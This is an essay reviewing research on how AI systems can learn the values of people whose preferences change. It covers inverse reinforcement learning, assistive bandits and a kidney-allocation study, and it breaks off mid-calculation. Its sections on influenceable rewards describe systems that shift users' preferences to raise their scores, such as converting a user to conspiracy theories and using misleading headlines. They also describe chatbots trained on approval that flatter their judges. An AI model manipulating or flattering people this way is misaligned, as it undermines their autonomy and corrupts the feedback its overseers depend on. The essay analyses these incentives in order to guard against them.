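People sometimes come to agree about questions that once divided them. Yudkowsky gives slavery and racial segregation as examples, and East Germans' views of the welfare state moved towards West Germans' after reunification. But people can also converge by copying their neighbours, as the bidders in Ariely and colleagues' noise markets seem to have done. The evidence for a single ideal would be stronger if several groups started with different values, had no contact with one another, learned the same facts and still ended up wanting the same things. By this standard, Yudkowsky's condition that people grow up together makes agreement more likely but also makes it weaker evidence for a single ideal.

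Leibo and colleagues conclude that some disagreements survive more education, information and time to think. They cite research on the moral judgements of liberals and conservatives and on motivated reasoning, in which people accept or reject arguments according to what they already believe. This is good evidence about people as they are, but motivated reasoning is one of the faults that an ideal adviser is supposed not to have, so disagreements that depend on it might disappear under ideal conditions. The surveys in which most adults' attitudes barely changed over the years have the same limitation. The dispute over whether coriander tastes of soap is a better example of stable disagreement, since nobody expects more reflection to end it. To find a moral dispute of this kind, researchers could look for opponents who know the same facts and can each state the other's case to the other's satisfaction,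 and see whether they still disagree.

There is less evidence about preferences that never settle. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who would regret marrying, because she would then adopt very high standards for marriage, but would also regret staying single, because she would then relax those standards. She could foresee both regrets perfectly and still have no settled view of which life is better. The example shows that full information needn't produce a stable preference, but not how often this happens. Rapid reversals seem to be rare, at least in social and political attitudes. Lersch found drift in these attitudes, but it was so slow that even a panel lasting several decades might not show whether people were settling down or would keep changing.

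## Learning a person's values from choices that change

An AI system that learns what someone values has to work from the choices she has made so far, because it can't wait decades to see whether her preferences settle. Those choices may suggest different values.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring someone's goals from her behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the system learns by trial and error to get high scores. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If a driver keeps taking the slower road along the river, the system might infer that she values the view. The method assumes that people act approximately optimally, as Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues explain in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026).

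Chatbot developers often use a related method. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a reward model to score the preferred answers higher. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, point out that developers usually collect the comparisons once and hold the reward model fixed while they train the chatbot. Both methods usually assume that each person has one fixed ranking and departs from it only by chance.

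### Twenty evenings of television

Suppose a viewer chooses each evening between a documentary and a comedy. She picks the documentary on 8 of the first 10 evenings and on 3 of the next 10. The standard logistic model says that she picks the documentary with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is the gap between her utility for the documentary and her utility for the comedy. If d is zero, she is equally likely to pick either. The best estimate of d is the natural logarithm of the number of documentaries divided by the number of comedies.

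| Evenings used | Documentaries | Estimated gap d | Predicted chance of a documentary next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 11 | 0.20 | 55% |
| First 10 | 8 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Last 10 | 3 | −0.85 | 30% |

A static learner would use all 20 evenings and conclude that she slightly prefers documentaries, which describes neither half of the record well. The evidence favours a change, but not overwhelmingly. A model with a separate gap for each half makes her choices about 14 times as probable as a model with one gap. Twice the natural logarithm of this ratio is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is about 5.3. If the gap had never changed, a statistic this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time by the usual approximation. That approximation is rough for so few choices, and an exact test gives about 7 per cent. Both percentages assume that we decided to split the record at ten evenings before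 seeing her choices.

Even if something did change, the test doesn't show what it was. She may have learned that the documentaries were duller than they sounded, or her interests may have drifted. The television service may have started putting comedies at the top of the screen. Or she may have started her exams and wanted something light until they were over. Each explanation could produce the same 20 choices, but they give a learner different reasons to trust the early choices, the late ones or neither.

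She may also have wanted documentaries all along but been too tired to pay attention on the last ten evenings. If she had chosen at random, she would have picked three or fewer about 17 per cent of the time. More evenings would help, because inattention can shrink the estimated gap but not reverse it. If she picked only 30 documentaries in the next 100 evenings, tiredness alone would be a poor explanation.

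### Separating goals from mistakes

A system that learns from a person's choices has to infer both what she wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including her biases and mistakes. Even a system that knew what she would do in every possible situation could attribute any goals to her by choosing a planner to match.

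For example, all of these would explain why Nora eats olives whenever she can.

| What Nora wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Olives | She is good at getting what she wants |
| To avoid olives | She always does the opposite of what would serve her |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She does whatever satisfies that want immediately |

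A preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, doesn't reliably rule out the other explanations, though most people would reject all but the first, perhaps because the others seem needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any such program must contain what is needed to produce Nora's behaviour. In any reasonable programming language, a few more lines can turn a program for her behaviour into the explanation that she follows a fixed routine, or the one that she wants to do exactly what she does. These empty explanations are therefore always among the simplest. The second explanation differs from the first only by a minus sign in front of her goals and another in front of her planner, so simplicity barely distinguishes loving olives from hating them.

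Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't claim to prove, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the empty ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and nobody has yet found a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

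This part of the argument is weaker because human behaviour is complicated, so the sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest one that produces it. Physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide in physics. But even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, the version with Nora's goals reversed would be only slightly longer, and the learner would have to take it almost as seriously.

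A learner can still predict what Nora will do, since all four explanations make the same predictions. As with the music listener, the problem arises when the learner is used to help her do better than she does by herself, because it then has to identify which of her actions were mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with a poker player who has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat it, but her opponent has been betting as though he holds them. She may stay in because she wants his money and trusts the odds. She may also stay in because she is attracted to him, believes from his confidence that he has the winning cards, and hopes to flatter him by letting him win. We could tell which explanation was right if we knew whether she had calculated the odds or studied his manner, but we would need a way to identify what each of her thoughts was about.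 We could also watch her play when she knew his cards, but we would then be assuming that she usually acts sensibly on what she wants.

To get an answer, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which goals are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption, built into the logistic model, is that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. This rules out the interpretation in which Nora hates olives. Other researchers assume particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimate a person's biases and goals together.

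In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader suggested that a system could first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values. Rohin Shah replied that this assumes people can be mistaken in everything they do except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most such assumptions, but the reader admitted they were almost certainly mistaken about how they want their life to go, too. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share some assumptions of this kind, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

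With the logistic assumption, we can infer that the viewer probably preferred documentaries at first and may have preferred comedies later. To decide which preference to act on, we need another assumption, such as that people's later choices are wiser because they have had more experience.

### Helping someone who is still learning her own taste

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a case where this assumption is reasonable. The person has a fixed taste but doesn't yet know what it is. The title refers to a standard problem in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that pay out at different unknown rates. In the paper's version, the person asks for one machine in each round, and a robot decides which one to play. She sees how much that machine pays, but the robot sees only which one she asked for.

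If the person already knew which machine was best and only made occasional slips, the robot could play the one she asked for most often, because random slips tend to cancel out. Its total expected loss would stay finite however long the game lasted. If she is still learning, the same rule can fail forever. Suppose Nora's first olive is bad. Her mistake reinforces itself, because she asks only for crackers from then on, the robot brings them, and, like Alice with the stew, she never discovers what she would have liked best.

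A better robot would bring Nora the food she had asked for most, except that it would sometimes bring each of the other foods, less and less often over time. Chan and colleagues proved that the robot's share of poor choices would then shrink towards zero, as long as Nora most often asked for the food that had pleased her most on average so far.

They also trained robots to help simulated people for 50 rounds with four options, each giving either one point or nothing. The table shows how many points the robot's help added or took away, compared with leaving the person alone.

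| How the simulated person learns | Robot models her learning correctly | Robot assumes she already knows her taste |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what has paid best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a choice that paid and drops one that didn't | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
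| Plans almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot that ignored people's learning made four of the five people worse off. In a separate test with only five choices, an algorithm that also ignored learning often ended up with a worse estimate of the true payoffs than it had started with. The near-optimal planner ended up slightly worse off even when the robot had the correct model. Chan and colleagues attribute this to their approximate training method, since a robot that copied her requests would have left her no worse off.

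People who are good at finding what they like aren't always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats a choice that was rewarded and drops one that wasn't will keep making poor choices forever if left alone. But a robot can always tell from her next request whether the last option was rewarded, so in this game a suitable robot could help her do as well as anyone can.

The robots also often failed when they assumed the wrong kind of learning. They helped the person who usually picked the option with the best past rewards only if they modelled her correctly. An assistant would therefore need to know how real people learn about their tastes, but Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people.

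Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to people who avoid risky options. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) describes a robot that learns how a person's preferences, goals and understanding of physics change.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked how much an observer could find out about a learner's taste just by watching her. How much depends on how she learns. Suppose we know only that, over time, she does almost as well on average as if she had always chosen her favourite. We can then identify her favourite but not how she ranks the rest, because she may settle on soup and hardly ever order the stew or the salad again.

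We can learn more if she keeps choosing dishes other than her favourite, and chooses the ones she likes better more often, because those choices reveal the rest of her ranking. Suppose her estimates of how much she likes each dish become accurate, and in the long run she orders soup 60 per cent of the time, stew 30 per cent and salad 10 per cent. Using the logistic rule, we can infer that she likes soup about 0.69 more than stew, and stew about 1.10 more than salad. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that we know how noisy her choices are. Like Chan and colleagues, they also assume that she has a fixed taste to learn.

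If tastes can change, an assistant has to keep checking what the person wants. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an assistant that never uses feedback on its actions will keep making mistakes at a steady rate, even if the person's preference switches only once. Suppose she switches between two options at a random point in 100 rounds. An assistant without feedback would make about 25 mistakes on average, even if it planned its choices in the best possible way. An assistant that corrected itself after its first mistake would make only one. This assumes that her reaction clearly shows what she wants now, which a single choice by our viewer wouldn't.

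*PEARL* (2026) reports a simulation in which the tastes of three quarters of users reversed over three rounds of training and then did not change again. By the tenth round, a method that had spent time exploring scored 3.6 points higher than one that always acted on its current best guess. The simulation left out tastes that keep drifting, on the grounds that real preferences settle after a transition. That may be true of someone's taste in films over a few months, but it is a less safe assumption for values over a lifetime, since Lersch found small but continuing trends in people's attitudes over decades.

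Another approach avoids inferring goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes that an assistant should increase the influence a person's actions have on her surroundings, partly because people may not know their goals or may change them. Such an assistant might clear the paths to both the kitchen and the garden without guessing where she wants to go. But it would still need some idea of which kinds of influence matter to her, since it can't clear every path at once.

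### Who should get the kidney

Keswani and colleagues studied how much real people's choices vary on a moral question. They asked people to imagine having to choose which of two patients would get the only available kidney. They described each patient with eight facts, including years on the waiting list, expected gain in years of life, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks, and Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions. Only 132 completed all five. The sessions were usually about two days apart, and each contained 60 comparisons. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the facts reordered and the patients sometimes switching sides so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs. In two of the six pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one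 favoured the other, while the other four pairs were more evenly balanced.

People departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when they found the pair difficult, weighed more of the facts, or took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't just random noise, but random noise would also make people less consistent on difficult pairs. In the logistic model, someone whose preferences never change departs from her usual answer 5 per cent of the time when the utility gap between the options is 3, and 27 per cent of the time when it is 1.

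This measure also ignores the order of the answers. Our viewer would get the same score whether she switched after ten evenings or alternated throughout. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often that person's models predicted the same choices for 10,000 new pairs. The predictions matched less often when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). As with the self-ratings of risk, steady noise wouldn't explain this decline, so some people probably changed how they decided, whether through reflection or growing boredom.

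The study doesn't show how many people changed. Keswani and colleagues mention significant shifts in several participants' models but give no count. They divided the 404 participants at the median for model stability and classified the 202 in the less stable half as having unstable models, so about half would have been in that group whether nearly everyone had changed or nearly no one had. They divided people by the consistency of their answers in the same way, which gave four groups.

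| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More consistent | More stable | 147 | They relied increasingly on the fact that mattered most to them |
| More consistent | Less stable | 49 | They did the same, but began by weighing more facts |
| Less consistent | More stable | 55 | They kept weighing many facts in much the same way |
| Less consistent | Less stable | 153 | They kept weighing many facts but changed how much each one counted |

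To see how this instability affects AI systems, Keswani and colleagues trained neural networks to predict each person's answers. With one common method, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was only 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's combined answers, but that model was less accurate for every group.

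A higher error rate doesn't prove that anyone's values changed, because random answers would also raise it. A decline in accuracy over time is better evidence. For the people who were unstable on both measures, a network trained on a single session became less accurate as they answered more questions, and the trend was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

Keswani and colleagues think a system should follow legitimate changes in preference, such as those that come from more experience and reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or wandering attention. But they don't sort their participants' changes this way, because choices alone don't show which kind of change occurred. Someone who came to rely mainly on years of life gained may have decided that this matters most, or may have stopped reading the other seven facts.

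Also, the participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions over less than two weeks, so the study provides little evidence about how much a transplant surgeon's views would change in ten years.

### What to collect besides choices

A learner could start by asking the same question several times in a short period. The viewer's choices differ in 36 per cent of pairs of evenings within the first run of ten, 47 per cent within the last run of ten, and 62 per cent of pairs with one evening from each run. If her choices had differed as often within each run as between the two, we would have no reason to suspect a change. Asking again some months later would show whether the switch lasted.

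It would also help to ask her why she switched and to have a record of what she knew, what the screen showed and what else was going on in her life.

| Why she switched | What would support this explanation | What the learner could use |
|---|---|---|
| She learned the documentaries were dull | She can say what disappointed her, and a better series wins her back | Her later choices, with the reason attached |
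| Her interests drifted | She knows nothing new about the programmes, and the switch lasts | Her later choices, with a date attached |
| The service promoted comedies | She returns to documentaries when the order on the screen is random | Her choices when the order is random |
| Her exams had started | She returns to documentaries when they end | A separate estimate for exam weeks |
| She was tired and chose carelessly | She contradicts herself within an evening | Choices made when she is rested |

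These explanations can overlap, since an exam might introduce her to comedies that she goes on to love. To treat her later choices as her values, rather than as one more fact about her, we still have to assume that she is entitled to revise her values.

People's stated reasons can also mislead. Keswani and colleagues asked those who finished all five sessions how much each fact had influenced them. The people with the most consistent answers gave scores that matched their choices less well than other people's did, apparently because they named more facts than they had used. They may have been describing how they thought they ought to choose. If so, their scores might still be good evidence of the values they endorsed. A learner could check by showing them the mismatch and asking whether to follow their scores or their choices.

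## When the learning system changes the person's preferences

A learning system that shows someone the mismatch between her stated reasons and her choices may lead her to revise either one. Any system that asks questions or displays options has effects like this, and many are harmless. They matter more when changing the person improves the system's score. Suppose engineers train a television service to get high ratings from a viewer who likes good documentaries, which are scarce, but could come to like comedies, which are plentiful. The service can raise its score by finding better documentaries or by getting her to like comedies. The second method would change the standard by which she rates programmes, whereas Stigler and Becker's advertisers changed only what buyers expected from a scarf.

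Telling the service to satisfy her preferences is then no longer enough, because the preferences she ends up with depend on what it shows her.

### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapted a standard model of decision-making to this problem. In the standard model, called a Markov decision process, a system takes actions that affect the state of the world and collects rewards according to a fixed reward function. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has five parts:

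- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person's mind from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in state of mind θ would give to that action and its result

A state of mind here includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so a change from θ to θ′ isn't always a change in preferences. A person in one state of mind can rate what happens while she is in another. For example, while sober, she can decide what a friend should do if she gets drunk and asks for her car keys.

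In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, he rates each round with conspiracy theories −100 and each round without them 10. Seeing them turns him into a believer, and he then rates rounds with them 100 and rounds without them −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original outlook. The total over ten rounds depends on whether it is calculated with his original ratings or his ratings as a believer.

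| Whose ratings count | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is in each round | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three rounds. With only two, it will leave him alone, because his ratings would then total 20, while conversion would bring ratings of −100 and then 100, which total zero. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

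### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could give a learning system that can change a person's preferences. They measure the system's influence by comparing the person's state of mind with what it would have been if the system had done nothing.

| What the system maximises | Influence it can reward | Where it is too cautious |
|---|---|---|
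| Her ratings at each moment | Making her easier to please | It may skip a good change that pays off only after scoring ends |
| Her final ratings of everything that happened | Any change that makes her look back with approval | Hardly anywhere |
| Her initial ratings | Keeping her as she was, or pushing her into a life she will come to hate | It gives no weight to what she later learns or comes to value |
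| The ratings she would have given over time without the system | Whatever those versions of her would have wanted | It gives no weight to improvements beyond those she would have made anyway |
| Her ratings at each moment, with no influence allowed | None | It may have to do nothing |
| Only her next rating | Changes that pay off at once | It can't plan help that takes several steps |
| The ratings of one state of mind that the designers consider correct | Whatever that version of her would want | It ignores every other version |
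| Improvements that every possible version of her accepts | Only changes that none of them rates below inaction | One objecting version is enough to block a change |

A system that uses a person's initial ratings can still change their preferences, even though using those ratings seems to remove any reason to do so. If Bob starts out believing conspiracy theories, the system will keep him believing them, and will convert him back if he happens to stop. Asking him again later may not help, since a believer will probably ask for more conspiracy theories.

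The same objective can also push someone away from his initial state of mind. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. An assistant that serves his initial wishes would encourage him until he became a poet, and he would then find he hated the life. The assistant would keep encouraging him, because this objective gives his dislike no weight.

A system that looks only one step ahead can't manipulate someone slowly, but it can still do harm quickly. Suppose a misleading headline earns a rating of 12 today instead of 10 and lowers the reader's rating to 7 on every later day because she trusts the service less. A system that considers only today will use the headline, but one that plans for a week won't, because the week's ratings would total 54 (12 plus six days at 7) instead of the 70 that honest headlines earn. Planning further ahead can therefore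 prevent some bad influence, but it also makes projects like Bob's conversion worthwhile for the system. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases where the person can change only once and can't change back. If her average rating would be higher after the change, a system that maximises the total of the ratings she gives at each moment will always change her, provided it plans far enough ahead.

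The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is the paper's own proposal. The system may adopt a policy only if every version of the person that it could bring about rates the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it looks for one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Bob's original self rates each round of conspiracy theories 110 lower than being left alone, so the system has to do nothing. ParetoUD protects every version of a person, but it rules out most projects on which the versions disagree.

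Several of these objectives resemble ones developers already use, though Carroll and colleagues warn that the match is only approximate. Recommender systems trained on clicks mostly maximise ratings at each moment. Training chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers is closer to using final or next ratings, so it can reward flattery that wins over the person judging.

Designers could restore a fixed target by treating Bob's state of mind as part of the world and writing a single reward function that covers both Bobs, but to write it they would first have to answer the original question of how much each Bob's ratings count. Becker's extended utility function took the same approach to a music listener's habits. Carroll and colleagues prove that a single function is always possible, though it may have to include the person's whole history.

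### A trainer, a tutor and the same numbers

Another of the paper's examples uses the same numbers for a case that most people would judge differently. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. A digital personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. If nudging Diana is right and converting Bob is wrong, no rule based only on the numbers can get both cases right.

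This is a good argument against looking for the answer in the ratings alone. It doesn't rule out a standard that uses more information, because Bob and Diana differ in ways that the model omits. Bob has come to believe false things, which may not be true of Diana.

An AI tutor is a harder test. Iris is eleven and would rather draw than do mathematics. Her school gives her an AI tutor, and a year later she does geometry problems for pleasure. Most parents would be delighted, but her initial ratings would have favoured more drawing, and ParetoUD would forbid the lessons if even one version of her preferred no tutor. Her final ratings favour the lessons, but they would equally favour a tutor that had made her love whatever was easiest to teach.

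Suppose a student who used to draw on Saturdays now spends them studying the subject her AI tutor teaches. Stigler and Becker could credit this to consumption capital, the accumulated knowledge and skill that make an activity more rewarding, rather than to a change of taste. If so, the tutor only had to teach her well. But a tutor could also make her crave its praise, or persuade her that people who draw are stupid, and she might spend her Saturdays the same way.

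### What experiments on real users have measured

These examples are thought experiments, with no data from real users. To show that a system changes what people want, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use it and later test their preferences away from it, giving everyone the same options and information. The best-known experiments don't meet this standard, for different reasons.

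Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users that altered which emotional posts appeared in their feeds. The emotions users expressed in their own posts then changed very slightly. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. They may have felt different or just imitated what they read, and neither would show that their preferences had changed.

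For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen people to stay off Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. These people followed the news less, held less polarised views on policy and reported slightly higher well-being, but how warmly they felt towards the two parties did not clearly change. Afterwards they used Facebook less and valued it less. Their preferences may have changed, or they may have discovered that they missed Facebook less than they expected. The experiment also removed the whole of Facebook, including friends' news and event invitations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the system that ranks the posts.

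Other findings are mainly about choices. Kanwal and Tran report that recommender systems narrow what people select without making them more satisfied, but people may select a narrower range because the systems show them less variety. In another experiment, simple automated agents in a network increased cooperation by encouraging particular pairs of people to cooperate. The participants may not have become kinder, since cooperating is more likely to benefit people whose neighbours also cooperate.

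Changing what people choose may change what they want later. Psychologists have found that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and Kanwal and Tran note that this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. A recommender system that influences someone's first choices in an unfamiliar kind of music might therefore influence their taste as well. This mechanism is plausible, but these findings don't measure what recommender systems do over several years.

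The evidence about chatbots has a similar gap. Carroll and colleagues cite research on flattery suggesting that training chatbots on people's approval can lead the chatbots to seek approval in ways that don't help people. This is evidence of a bad incentive, but to show that preferences changed, researchers would have to find that users still wanted different things after they stopped talking to the chatbot.

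### Judging how the change came about

Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether the tutor should have changed Iris. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper by Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are better. It depends mainly on how far the person directs the process and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. For example, someone who comes to love jazz by going to concerts because she suspects she is missing something directs her own change, while someone who comes to love the same music because a cult drugs and pressures its members does not.

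By this standard, the tutor does well if Iris can ask for something else, take a break or tell it she's had enough geometry, and badly if it acts displeased whenever she draws. But children rarely choose their lessons, so if a change is legitimate only when the person can stop it, much of ordinary schooling is illegitimate. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and regards education as one of the cases that could improve it. Some worthwhile changes also can't be interrupted halfway. Iris might agree to a month of hard practice on condition that nobody lets her quit in the second week, and be glad of the arrangement both before and after.

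The warning against preventing change applies equally to tutoring software. If the software detected that Iris liked drawing and turned every lesson into a drawing exercise, it would fully satisfy her existing preference, but she might never learn what a proof is.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) propose in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that we ask people how they want to change. They distinguish a person's wishes about what she will want from her wishes about how she comes to want it, and call the latter preference-change preferences. Iris might like the idea of enjoying mathematics but object to a tutor that gets her there by flattery. Or she might accept being shown a beautiful proof but not want to enjoy mathematics, because she fears having less time to draw.

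A good result doesn't excuse every method of changing someone's preferences. Franklin and colleagues draw on the argument that subliminal influence undermines autonomy because the person can't correctly understand why she has her new preference. That seems right for hidden messages, but few people know where most of their tastes came from. If Iris picks up her enthusiasm from a cheerful teacher without noticing, we would hardly say the teacher manipulated her.

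Asking her may not settle the question either. At eleven, she may have no view about how her preferences should change. If she has one, the tutor could change that too, for example by persuading her that clever children don't mind being steered. We could instead use the view she held before the lessons began, but then an eleven-year-old's fear of becoming boring could rule out mathematics for good. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak wish about what to want shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. That is sensible, but it still requires someone to judge how strong the wish and the preference are.

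### Values with their reasons attached

Another approach is to record why people want things. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a bare preference ranking can't distinguish a value from an addiction or a passing fashion. It calls for "thick models of value", which would include a person's reasons and the connections between the things she cares about. Someone who says she wants to be healthy might mean that she enjoys running with friends, not that she wants the best possible blood test results.

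One version describes a value by what a person pays attention to when she makes a choice that matters to her. Before the tutor, Iris might have looked only at whether an answer was right, but now she looks for the step that makes a proof work. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value can be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or if it reconciles two values that used to conflict. For example, respect for the listener can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. By this test, Iris's new interest in why an answer is right looks like an improvement, because she can say what she used to miss.

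The test works less well for the hours she used to spend drawing. She made no mistake when she preferred drawing, and her love of geometry takes up her Saturdays without reconciling the two activities. If every legitimate change had to correct an error, the tutor could be justified in teaching her what a proof is but not in making her prefer proofs to drawing.

The reasons a person gives for a changed preference can also come from the system that changed it. Bob the believer would say that he used to overlook hidden connections and now notices them, which sounds like correcting an omission. We can reject his account only if we know that the connections aren't there. There may be no such check when the change is about what matters rather than what is true. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether an AI agent is giving someone genuine moral help or subtly manipulating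 them.

Their approach still makes some failures easier to notice. If the tutor's engineers measured only correct answers per hour, Iris might start to care about that number. A record of her reasons could show that she had stopped looking for good proofs, even if she still chose the same lessons.

### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran go further and propose that designers govern how preferences form. They think that Carroll and colleagues were right to model changing preferences, but that ParetoUD would recommend doing nothing too often. Their model tracks the person's beliefs separately from her preferences. It also separates the system's actions from the design of the interaction, such as which buttons a screen has. The system tries to increase the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five constraints.

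| Constraint | What it requires | The tutor and Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between her urges, goals, identity and values | Geometry shouldn't leave her at war with her idea of herself as an artist |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret when she looks back at the end | She is glad that she had the lessons |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast compared with a baseline | She changes at most somewhat more than she would have with another teacher |
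| Epistemic integrity | Her factual beliefs don't become less accurate | The tutor doesn't tell her that all mathematicians get rich |
| Empowerment | Her options stay open when it is unclear what she wants | She can still go to art school |

Requiring accurate beliefs distinguishes Bob from Diana, which the ratings could not do, and also permits some changes of preference. Kanwal and Tran say they found in earlier research that students' preferences about their education could rest on mistaken theories, and that correcting the mistakes changed the preferences. A tutor could correct Iris's false belief that girls are bad at geometry without changing her taste.

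Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final ratings, because someone whom a system has changed completely may fully approve in hindsight. The other constraints therefore have to rule out manipulation. The main one for this purpose is bounded influence, which compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have had under a baseline. For a tutoring system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline.

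Suppose that Iris's liking for mathematics starts at 2 on a ten-point scale. A human tutor would raise it by 0.2 points a week and the AI tutor raises it by 0.6, so the gap between the two results grows by 0.4 points each week. Kanwal and Tran's formula adds up the weekly gaps and limits the total. The total would be 8.4 after six weeks and 11.2 after seven, so with a limit of 10, the AI tutor would have to slow down before the seventh week. If the baseline were no tutor instead of a human one, and her liking would stay the same without a tutor, the AI tutor would have to slow down before the sixth week.

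The formula also counts a lasting change again every week. If the AI tutor stopped after five weeks, with Iris 2 points above where a human tutor would have left her, and the gap never closed, the gap would still add 2 to the total each week. The total would eventually exceed any limit, so the rule would penalise the tutor for giving Iris a lasting love of mathematics. Kanwal and Tran intend another limit to control the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any time, however slowly the gap grew. Designers could avoid both problems by measuring how much the gap changes each week.

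The choice of baseline matters. If Iris would otherwise have had a bad teacher who made her hate numbers, keeping her preferences close to that baseline would not help her. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave the limits, the measures of distance and the details of each constraint for later work, so nobody can yet use their proposal to approve or reject a real tutor.

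### Whether the standard is itself a fixed value

Each of these proposals lets Iris's preferences change but holds something else fixed, such as control over her own development, her wishes about how to change or the accuracy of her beliefs. A critic can object that this only replaces fixed preferences with a fixed standard for which changes are legitimate. Suppose Iris grows up to think that self-direction is overrated and that adults should mould children firmly. Keeping the standard the same would impose a value she rejects, but if it changes with her, a system could avoid it by persuading her to give it up.

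The critic is right that none of these standards is neutral. Carroll and colleagues say that choosing an objective requires a normative judgment, and Kanwal and Tran call their constraints one possible set, not the only correct one. A family that values obedience might reasonably ask why a software company's idea of autonomy should govern their daughter's lessons.

A fixed rule about how people may change allows many more outcomes than a fixed ranking of what they should want. Under a rule against deceiving her, Iris can become a mathematician, an illustrator or neither. The rule also doesn't require her to have had a true preference all along. It is stable because of the people who adopt it, so it doesn't support Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are stable.

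People could also revise the rule without letting the tutor rewrite it. For example, a school could review the rule every few years with parents and former pupils, excluding the tutor and the company that sells it from the discussion. This wouldn't guarantee a good rule. The tutor would have helped form the former pupils' views, so the school would have reason to include some people who had learned mathematics another way.

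## Combining preferences across times and people

A school that reviews its tutoring rules with parents and former pupils has to decide how much weight to give each group. A person planning her own future faces a similar problem, because her preferences may change.

### One person with several sets of preferences

Suppose Nora has to choose between a job abroad (A) and a job near home (B). Today she rates A at 10 and B at 6. If she goes abroad, she will tire of the travelling and come to rate A at 7. If she stays, she will grow attached to the place and come to rate B at 12. Today she prefers A, but she would be more satisfied later with B.

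She could take a weighted average, giving today's rating a weight of w and the later rating the rest:

A: 10w + 7(1 − w) = 7 + 3w

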